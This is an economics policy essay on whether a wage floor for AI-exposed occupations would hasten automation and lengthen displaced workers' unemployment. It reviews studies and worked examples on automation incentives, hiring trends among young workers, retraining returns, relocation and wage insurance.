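Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied workers rather than machines, using US household survey data from 1980 to 2015 on people with no more than a high-school education. They classed a job as automatable if it was in the top third for routine tasks relative to manual and abstract ones. The table shows how the automatable share of these workers' jobs changed after a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

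| Industry | Automatable share of jobs | Change, percentage points | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | −0.31 | −0.58 to −0.04 |
| Manufacturing | 41% | −0.73 | −1.51 to +0.05 |
| Transport | 22% | −0.52 | −1.01 to −0.03 |
| Finance | 39% | −0.02 | −1.18 to +1.14 |
| Public administration | 37% | −0.13 | −1.99 to +1.73 |

Of these industries, finance most resembles AI-exposed office work, because many of its automatable jobs are administrative. The estimated effect in finance is almost zero, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be larger than the one in manufacturing.

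A smaller share of automatable jobs may not mean more people out of work, since some workers move to other jobs, so Lordan and Neumark checked whether people in automatable jobs still had any job a year later. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage raised the share without a job by about 1 in 10,000, relative to people in less routine jobs in the same area and year. Among workers aged 40 and over, the effect was about 24 in 10,000 in manufacturing and about 13 in 10,000 in finance, though the finance estimate was of borderline statistical significance. These figures include people who retired or stopped looking for work, so they do not measure unemployment.

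The surveys don't record whether a machine replaced anyone, and a routine job might also disappear because the employer closed or moved the work abroad. When Lordan and Neumark allowed each state its own long-term trend, most estimates in the table's analysis lost statistical significance, though their sizes were generally similar. Lordan and Neumark object that a straight-line trend over 35 years is unrealistic.

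Aaronson and Phelan found that minimum-wage rises between 1999 and 2009 led to job losses in routine cognitive work but not in routine manual work. Language models mostly do cognitive work, so this is some reason to expect that a wage floor would lead employers to automate office work. But routine cognitive work at the minimum wage often means operating a till, which has little in common with office work such as assessing an insurance claim.

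### Inventing labour-saving technology

Higher wages may also affect which machines companies develop. In *The Effect of Labor Cost on Labor-Saving Innovation*, Nain and Wang found that larger minimum-wage rises were followed by larger increases in applications for automation patents. They searched patents for words such as "robot" and "automatic", and compared the two years before and after each federal or state increase between 1987 and 2017, according to their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

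Other patents did not increase, which suggests that the rises did not coincide with a general boom in innovation. The result also held when Nain and Wang compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Small firms in manufacturing and information accounted for the increase.

After minimum-wage rises, 10 per cent more automation patents were associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of employment held by workers in routine jobs who had no college education. The new inventions probably did not cause all of this fall, because a patent application often takes years to become a working product, and firms in other states can buy the product too.

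An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The Effect of Labor Cost on Innovation* (Nain and Wang, 2019), reported that companies' overall innovation fell after minimum-wage rises, but fell less among firms developing technology that reduces the need for unskilled labour. Both papers suggest a shift towards labour-saving technology, but they give weaker evidence that the total amount of it grows.

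*Induced Automation* (2022) estimates that, across countries, 10 per cent higher low-skill wages lead to 20 to 50 per cent more automation innovation. It also finds that after Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s made low-paid labour cheaper, foreign firms that were more exposed to Germany reduced their automation innovation relative to others.

If companies invent for the markets they sell to, a wage floor for one occupation in one country should have little effect on the development of general-purpose AI models, which AI companies sell worldwide. It could matter more to a small firm that sells claims-handling software to that country's insurers.

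In *How Minimum Wages Affect Automation and Innovation in a Schumpeterian Economy*, Chu, Cozzi and colleagues (2026) explain how a higher minimum wage can even reduce automation. In their model, skilled workers can either produce goods or develop new technology, and a higher minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment. If skilled workers can easily take over the low-skilled work, firms move them into production, leaving fewer to develop automation. If production needs both kinds of worker together, skilled workers move from production into developing technology, and automation increases.

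Their Chinese data fit the case in which skilled workers take over, and higher minimum wages there reduced automation patents. But Lichtenberg cites a study of Chinese firms from 2008 to 2012 that found higher minimum wages made robot adoption more likely. Both findings can be true, because Chinese factories can buy robots invented elsewhere.

### What AI costs compared with a worker

Robots and AI differ most in cost. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while AI agents running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39. The paper notes that employers can save this money only once the agents' work is good enough, and that people may still need to check it. Newer models can do more of these tasks well, which probably affects employers' decisions more than a wage change of a few dollars.

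If computing costs $2.39 and a person costs $24.79, AI is cheaper under the cost rule as long as checking and correcting its work takes less than 90.4 per cent of the time a person would need to do the whole task. A floor that raised human pay by 10 per cent would raise that limit only to 91.2 per cent. For nearly every task, AI would therefore be either worth using at both wages or too unreliable at both. The table repeats the calculation for more expensive AI.

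| Computing cost, as a share of human pay | Most checking time at which AI is cheaper | The same, with 10 per cent higher pay | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |

If checking times were spread evenly across tasks, a wage floor would move about nine times as many tasks to AI when computing cost 90 per cent of a worker's pay as when it cost 10 per cent.

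Data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also suggest that small changes in cost have little effect on automation. Anthropic (2025) found that businesses used Claude most for computing and mathematical tasks, even though these cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks. It concluded that cost plays an "immaterial role" in which tasks businesses automate. But the more expensive tasks may be worth more to those businesses. The data also cover only firms that already pay for Claude, so they leave out any that found AI too expensive.

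Setting up AI can cost far more than running it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a default fixed cost of about $3.5 million for implementing a system and maintaining it over its life. Suppose the system lasts five years and, once running, replaces work at a cost of $12 an hour. At a wage of $32, it saves about $200,000 per full-time worker over the five years, so a firm needs at least 18 such workers to justify it. If a floor raises the wage to $38, the saving is $260,000 and 14 workers are enough. The floor would therefore change the decision for firms with 14 to 17 workers.

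A firm that buys a ready-made product should face much lower set-up costs, though probably not zero. Stevens found that the firms most reliant on freelancers increased their AI spending earliest. His explanation is that they could spread the cost of trying out AI over more work. Where pay is low, even modest set-up costs can prevent automation. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which focuses on Kenya, reports that the gains in low-wage settings do not yet outweigh the initial costs and risks. It also notes that firms can move staff to other tasks, which delays layoffs.

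A wage floor protects pay least where AI does exactly the same work as people. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers who are perfect substitutes for AI earn a wage equal to the price of AI. If the law required employers to pay more than that, they would have no reason to employ these workers.

When AI is getting cheaper, a wage floor may mainly change when employers automate. If the cost of using AI for a task fell by 30 per cent a year, raising the wage from $32 to $38 would bring the switch to AI forward by about six months. If the cost fell by only 10 per cent a year, the switch would come about 20 months earlier. The workers would lose their jobs sooner, but their unemployment would not necessarily last longer.

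### Why dearer labour and cheaper AI have different effects

Under the cost rule, raising the wage from $32 to $38 moves as many tasks to AI as a 16 per cent fall in the price of computing. But a higher wage raises the employer's costs, while cheaper computing lowers them, so that the employer can reduce prices, sell more and keep some of the staff it would otherwise have dismissed.

A higher wage floor may reduce employers' use of AI if they use it alongside their staff. For example, an employer that gives every support agent an AI assistant will need fewer AI assistants if a higher floor leads it to employ fewer agents. In the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, whether cheaper AI adds or removes formal jobs also depends on whether AI replaces workers or is used alongside them. They assume each case in turn and do not estimate which one holds.

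They cite a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 per cent, with the largest gains among less experienced staff. They take this as a sign that AI may complement such workers in some occupations. But if the number of customer calls stays the same, a team that works 15 per cent faster needs 13 per cent fewer people.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms automate more than is good for them as a group. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less at every firm in the sector. With ten firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales its layoffs cause. The table applies the paper's equations to a sector with many firms. At the start, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income.

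| | Start | Wage rises by 0.10 | AI cost falls by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage per task | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| AI cost per task | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of tasks firms automate | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Share that would maximise joint profits | 35% | 41.5% | 45% |
| Average cost per task, including integrating AI | 0.755 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The higher wage and the cheaper AI widen the gap between the wage and the cost of AI by the same amount, and firms automate 80 per cent of tasks in either case. The higher wage raises firms' average cost by about 3 per cent, while cheaper AI lowers it by 10 per cent. Excess automation is slightly larger with the higher wage, because each displaced worker had more income to lose.

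The paper recommends a tax on automation. In this example, a tax of 0.10 per automated task would cancel the extra incentive to automate that the higher wage creates. In another version of the model, wages can adjust. Falling pay can then keep firms from automating at all if there are few firms, but it does not remove the excess automation once they start. A wage floor would limit that protection by stopping pay from falling below the floor.

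The size of the excess depends on strong assumptions. In the basic model, firms' owners spend none of their gains in the sector, and output stays the same however much costs change. Some excess automation remains in an extension where owners do spend there. The model predicts how many workers lose their jobs but not how long they search for new ones, so it cannot show whether a queue would form.

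Search is central to Fofanah's simulation. In it, 300 people and an unlimited supply of AI systems compete for jobs at 25 firms. Firms can expand or shrink, but wages are fixed. Without AI, the firms have about 250 jobs in total. The table shows how the results change with the cost of AI.

| AI cost, as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | People dismissed | Posts, including those AI fills |
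|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

In the simulation, unemployment rises most when AI costs as much as a person, even though no one is dismissed. Cheap AI makes firms expand, and people get some of the new jobs. At equal cost, firms have less reason to expand, but AI still fills many vacancies because it is available immediately and in unlimited supply. Firms would prefer a human applicant, but often no suitable one has applied yet. The result therefore depends on people being slow to find vacancies. Real employers can advertise for longer, and they have little reason to choose AI at the same price if a suitable person will apply next week.

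The numbers are not forecasts either. Roughly a third of the people in the main simulation are unemployed after AI arrives, and the rise in unemployment ranges from almost nothing to 7.2 points, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

In the table, Fofanah varies the cost of AI and holds the wage constant, so a wider gap between the two comes with lower costs for firms. A wage floor widens the gap by raising firms' costs, which gives them no reason to expand. The table is therefore not evidence that a wage floor reduces unemployment by making AI relatively cheaper.

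Under his rule for dismissals, a floor would do the most harm where AI is almost cheap enough to replace workers already. With the wage before the floor set at 1 per period, a firm replaces a worker if the saving over 12 periods exceeds a firing cost of 2. When AI costs 0.9 per period, the saving is 1.2 and the worker stays. A floor of 1.1 would double the saving to 2.4, and the firm would dismiss the worker. When AI costs 0.7, the saving is 3.6 even without a floor, so the firm dismisses the worker either way.

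When AI costs 70 per cent of the wage, about 94 per cent of the workers whom firms dismiss in the simulation eventually find work again. Only about 4 of the 12 people out of work because of AI at the end of the simulation are dismissed workers, and most of the others lost out in the competition for vacancies. But everyone in the simulation earns the same fixed wage, so dismissed workers have no better-paid job to wait for. If a wage floor applied to their old occupation and other jobs paid less, some of them might turn down jobs that they accept in the simulation.

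## What happens to displaced workers: unemployment, retraining and relocation

American records up to late 2026 resemble Fofanah's simulation. They contain little sign of mass layoffs in AI-exposed occupations, but clearer signs that employers are hiring fewer beginners.

### Low unemployment, few new jobs

Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, puts US unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Yet the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. Unemployment can stay low without much hiring because the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed, so fewer new people need jobs. Insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row.

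White-collar work accounts for much of the weakness. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace (described in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so more than half of the shortfall is jobs that were never added. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring, and says that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

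### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

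| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent, while that of other young workers grew by 10 per cent. Employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

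Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated hiring from departures, and found that the gap in young people's employment between exposed and the least exposed jobs came from hiring. Young people's departures from exposed jobs fell by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, whereas dismissals should have raised them. Employment losses were largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while young workers' employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

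Base pay did not show the same divergence. If this continues, a floor set at today's pay would add little to unemployment, because employers would have paid that much anyway. A floor linked to prices could add somewhat more, because it would prevent the fall in real pay that is already happening. According to Carbonaro, average hourly earnings across the economy rose 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by nearly 4 per cent.

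### How much of this is AI?

The payroll study describes a pattern and does not claim to have isolated AI's effect. Its main weakness is that the result is sensitive to adjustment for education. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points, which is only borderline significant. In a second set of firms, the adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may do best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

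The timing also makes it harder to attribute the gap to AI. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and unemployment-insurance records show the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rising from early 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They acknowledge that the divergence is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

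*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant overall trend in the share of new unemployment claims filed by workers from AI-exposed occupations. The study matched each claim to the AI exposure of the claimant's last occupation. Workers from the most exposed quarter of occupations filed 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8 per cent in 2017–19. Claims rose and stayed high among graduates from exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. Technology industries had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI may not be the reason.

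The method can detect AI layoffs, since claims from exposed workers jumped after the announcements most plausibly linked to AI, but there were too few such layoffs to move the state total. Later data show a similar pattern. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows about 49,800 new claims from highly exposed occupations in October 2026, slightly fewer than in September.

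Hyman and colleagues cite two other studies that found no broad effect. Yale's Budget Lab found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed Americans, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in employment at Danish firms that adopted AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to fill.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Government surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted in the unemployment rate for programmers or analysts. Many young people have also earned too little to qualify for unemployment benefits. A large fall in hiring could therefore have little effect on unemployment by occupation or on benefit claims. The evidence suggests that hiring of beginners has slowed, with AI a likely but unproven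 cause. It also suggests that unemployment has not generally risen among people who already worked in exposed occupations.

### Why missing hires are different from layoffs

A graduate who can't find a first job may be unemployed, but she isn't a displaced worker. She has no old job to wait for and few skills that would go unused in another career. If insurers stop taking trainees, she can apply to a hospital or a school instead. A new computing graduate would lose more by changing fields, though less than a programmer with fifteen years' experience.

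Hiring cuts still affect displaced workers, who need the same vacancies. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and every level of exposure. Under Mincer's formula, fewer vacancies mean a shorter queue if people know how few there are. But a laid-off 40-year-old analyst can also see that exposed occupations employ more people her age than in 2022. She could reasonably conclude that employers still want experienced staff, and wait for a vacancy.

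A wage floor could also lead employers to cut jobs through layoffs rather than reduced hiring. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 jobs and 200 people leave it each year. Employers who want 100 fewer staff can hire 100 replacements instead of 200 and dismiss nobody. Now suppose the floor makes these jobs so much better than the alternatives that only 80 people leave. To cut 100 jobs, employers would have to stop hiring and dismiss 20 people. Employment falls to 900 in both cases, but in the second, 20 workers are displaced and the occupation has no vacancies for them.

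The California tracker would miss much of a floor's effect because it counts people when they start a claim. If a floor doubled the average length of unemployment without causing more layoffs, the number of new claims would not change. Researchers would need to follow the same people until they found work.

### Where call-centre workers go

Call centres are an early example of an exposed occupation shrinking. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, finds that employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak and has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters. The decline began in rich countries.

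In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call-centre workers who left took other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Although white-collar work in these countries was still growing, only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients to use a product), or software and data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher.

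Some of those who moved had probably resigned, and the figures exclude people who found no work. They therefore show where people can go, but not how likely a displaced worker is to get there. Some economists doubt that offshore call centres will keep shrinking. In a Fortune article (2026), the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI could make hiring across borders easier by lowering language barriers. That would help workers in Manila, but some workers in Ohio might lose their jobs.

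The most common destinations are also exposed to AI. A wage floor for every highly exposed occupation would cover much sales and office work, including the jobs that half of these movers took. Employers there might then hire fewer newcomers.

### What retraining is worth

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) measured the returns to training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal programme for job-seekers, and its predecessor. They paired each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both had left jobs in the same broad occupational group with similar exposure to AI, and had finished the programme in the same year.

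Among people from highly exposed occupations, trainees earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 per cent) more per quarter than the workers they were matched with. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained only about $1,040. A later version of the paper, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), adds data for 2024 and finds that the return to training for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work.

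These gains are relative to similar job-seekers, so trainees may still have earned less than in their old jobs. They also leave out the pay people give up while training. The table estimates how long a trainee would need to recover that pay, assuming the alternative was a job at $30,000 a year, training is free and all figures are in the same year's prices.

| Gain from training, per quarter | Years to recover six months without pay | Years to recover a year without pay |
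|---|---|---|
| $1,040 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| $1,470 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| $3,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A short course pays off for almost anyone who can find work afterwards. A full year of training pays off for a 35-year-old at any of the returns, but not for a 60-year-old at the lower ones. Training is cheapest for people who have no job offer, because they give up little pay while they train.

Several things could make the estimates too optimistic. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may choose people who would have done well anyway. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, although relaxing this restriction hardly changed the results. Earnings records stop three quarters after the programme. The gains also came mostly from years when employers were short of workers. If AI put many people out of work at once, employers would have less need to consider someone with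 a new certificate and no experience.

Hyman and colleagues estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them can get higher pay in more AI-intensive work. Legal occupations, whose largest group in the data is paralegals, rank highest. If a wage floor covered exposed occupations, these workers would be moving from one covered occupation to another, so even successful retraining would leave them competing for covered jobs.

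Randomised trials avoid the problem of caseworkers choosing the trainees. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of sector-based programmes, which train low-wage workers for particular industries such as health care or information technology. Earnings rose by more than 10 per cent, and by over 30 per cent in the most successful programme, mostly because participants got better-paid jobs. But the programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation before holding a lottery for places. The trials are therefore good evidence that training can work for people who pass such screening, but weaker evidence about how it would work for an entire office staff who have just been laid off.

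### Savings help people move, and also help them wait

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score gives equal weight to savings, how similar the occupation's skills are to those used in other jobs, how dense the local labour markets are, and the share of workers under 55.

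Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million were in occupations in the lowest quarter for that capacity. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work. Another version, a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre, covers fewer occupations and gives a figure of 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

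| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Capacity to adapt, percentile | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

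The index measures how much harm a job loss would do, and savings reduce that harm partly by letting people search for longer. A high score therefore does not mean that someone would leave the queue quickly. Exposure is much more closely correlated with savings (0.59) than with transferable skills (0.23), so many exposed workers score well at least partly because they can afford to wait. This is good for them but would not keep unemployment down under a wage floor.

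Dense labour markets could also either shorten or lengthen displaced workers' unemployment. Manning and Aguirre cite Bleakley and Lin, who found that people displaced by plant closures were less likely to change occupation in denser areas. Where many insurers have offices, a claims adjuster has a better chance of getting back into the same work. But if a wage floor limited the number of those jobs, she might search longer before giving up because she would have more employers to try.

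Transferable skills have the clearest effect because they raise what workers can earn in other jobs. In one study that Manning and Aguirre review, workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 per cent smaller after displacement. This difference is modest, so retraining would have to improve workers' prospects considerably to shorten a job queue by much.

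### Losses that last for years

Job loss can lower someone's earnings for a decade or more. The studies Manning and Aguirre bring together differ on who loses most. Braga found that wages fell by 20 per cent among displaced workers with a bachelor's degree but by only 3 per cent among high school dropouts, perhaps because graduates lose more employer-specific training. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among the better educated.

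The size of the queue depends heavily on how much workers lose by changing occupation. In the earlier example with 70 covered jobs for 100 workers, Braga's figure of 20 per cent would leave 17.5 people unemployed, and the figure of 3 per cent would leave about two. But these figures also include losses from leaving the old employer. A displaced adjuster who found work at another insurer would lose her seniority too, so waiting for such a job would not spare her that part of the loss. The loss from changing occupation is probably well below 20 per cent for many graduates.

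The kind of job people move to also matters. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to more skilled jobs caught up within seven years with what they would have earned without being displaced, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did. So someone who turns down shop work for three months to find a job that uses her skills may be making a sensible choice, even though she adds to unemployment in the meantime.

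Older workers have the most difficulty after losing a job. In the United States, Farber found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Couch and Placzek found that older workers' earnings losses were more than twice as large as younger workers'. Older workers also have fewer years to recover the cost of training, and studies find them less willing to retrain, relocate or change occupation.

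### Moving house

About 8 per cent of Americans changed address each year in the early 2020s, compared with about 20 per cent in the 1960s, according to the Census Bureau. More than half of those who moved in the early 2020s stayed within the same county. Even large local job losses have not led many more people to move. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the working-age population hardly fell in areas where competition from Chinese imports closed factories in the 2000s. Many people stayed even though jobs were scarce, and employment in these areas remained low for years.

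Age again makes a difference. Gathmann and colleagues, also cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that employment among workers aged 51 to 65 was still 3.4 percentage points lower four years after a mass layoff. Workers under 50 had almost no lasting loss because they were more willing to move.

Relocation would help most AI-exposed workers less than it could have helped factory workers. Manning and Aguirre calculated the share of workers in each American town and city who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. In nine out of ten places, the share was between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent. Factory workers could move to places that still had the jobs their town had lost, but a secretary who leaves Ohio for Texas will find employers there using the same software. The main exceptions are places such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where a university or state government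 employs many of the clerks, so a clerk has few other employers to try without moving.

Relocation matters more if only one state sets a floor. The floor would not cover the same occupation in the next state, so a displaced worker could move there and keep using her skills at a lower wage. With a national floor, she would have to change occupation to find work the floor doesn't cover.

### What people will accept, and what waiting costs

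Most spells of unemployment are short, but long ones are common enough to matter. In late 2025, about a quarter of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That share overstates how many spells become long, because people with long spells are more likely to be unemployed on the day of the survey.

People can also wait for well-paid jobs without a wage floor. Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller surveyed unemployed people in New Jersey every week in 2009 and 2010. The lowest pay respondents would accept averaged about the same as their old pay and fell only slowly over the months. A standard model of job search predicts a lower figure and a faster fall. Many respondents seemed to misjudge their chances or to treat their old wage as the proper rate. If displaced workers hold out for their old pay even without a floor, a floor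 adds less to the queue than the Harris–Todaro model predicts. It could still prolong the wait, because workers would see from advertisements that jobs at their old pay exist.

How much income a worker gives up by waiting depends on unemployment benefits and the wage available elsewhere. California pays half of a worker's previous wage in unemployment benefit, up to $450 a week for 26 weeks, as Hyman and colleagues explain. The table applies this to two invented workers on 40-hour weeks. The analyst's old occupation has a wage floor of $38 an hour, and she could earn $20 elsewhere. The support agent's has a floor of $20, and he could earn $18 elsewhere.

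| | Analyst | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay in the old occupation | $1,520 | $800 |
| Weekly pay in other work | $800 | $720 |
| Weekly unemployment benefit | $450 | $400 |
| Income lost by waiting a week | $350 | $320 |
| Weeks back in the old occupation needed to recover it | 0.5 | 4 |
| The same, once benefits have run out | 1.1 | 9 |

The analyst and the support agent lose about the same amount by turning down other work. Once back in their old kind of job, she recovers it within days, while he needs a month. He should therefore take the $18 job unless he expects a vacancy very soon. She can justify waiting for months, as long as she has the savings and a realistic chance of a job.

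The result for the analyst depends on the assumption that she could earn $20 elsewhere. If she could earn $32, a week of waiting would cost her $830 and take about three and a half weeks to recover, nearly as long as for the support agent. At the same wage floor, a financial analyst who can move into a bank's compliance department may therefore not queue at all, while one whose expertise no other employer needs may queue for a long time.

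### Wage insurance

The United States has tried wage insurance on a small scale for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Those aged 50 or over who took a new job paying no more than $50,000 a year could claim half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Congress let the wider programme that included it lapse in July 2022, closing it to new groups of workers.

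Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the effects of wage insurance by comparing otherwise similar workers on either side of its age limit. Eligible workers were more likely to be employed in the first years after losing their jobs, and earned more in total over the longer run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. This is the best direct evidence that a payment tied to taking a new job can shorten displaced workers' time out of work. However, the workers studied were near 50 and had mostly worked in manufacturing, and none of them had jobs with an occupational wage floor to wait for.

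On the same terms, the analyst in the table would receive $360 a week on top of her $800. That would raise what she gives up by waiting from $350 to $710 a week, but she would reach the $10,000 limit after 28 weeks. The support agent would receive $40 a week and stay well below the limit. A scheme meant to offset a floor for well-paid occupations would need a higher limit, or payments would run out before the pay gap closed.

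### Who would stay in the queue

The hiring slowdown has so far most affected people early in their careers, who can also move most easily. A wage floor might leave more of them searching for work, but few would have a strong reason to wait for a job in one particular occupation.

Support agents and general office staff should also face a short queue for jobs covered by the floor, as long as similar jobs remain uncovered and pay only a little less. A short queue would not mean that they had adapted well, because many have little in savings and would have to accept a pay cut quickly, and some older clerks would stop looking for work and so drop out of the unemployment figures.

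Well-paid workers under about 50 might either wait for work in their old occupation or leave it. Those with widely useful skills lose little by moving, and retraining has recently paid well for people leaving exposed jobs, though the evidence comes mostly from workers on modest incomes. Experienced specialists with savings and poor alternatives are likely to wait longest. For example, a 57-year-old translator whose only other job offers are in shops might never earn enough from a year of training for it to pay for itself, and she would face competition from the same software in any city.
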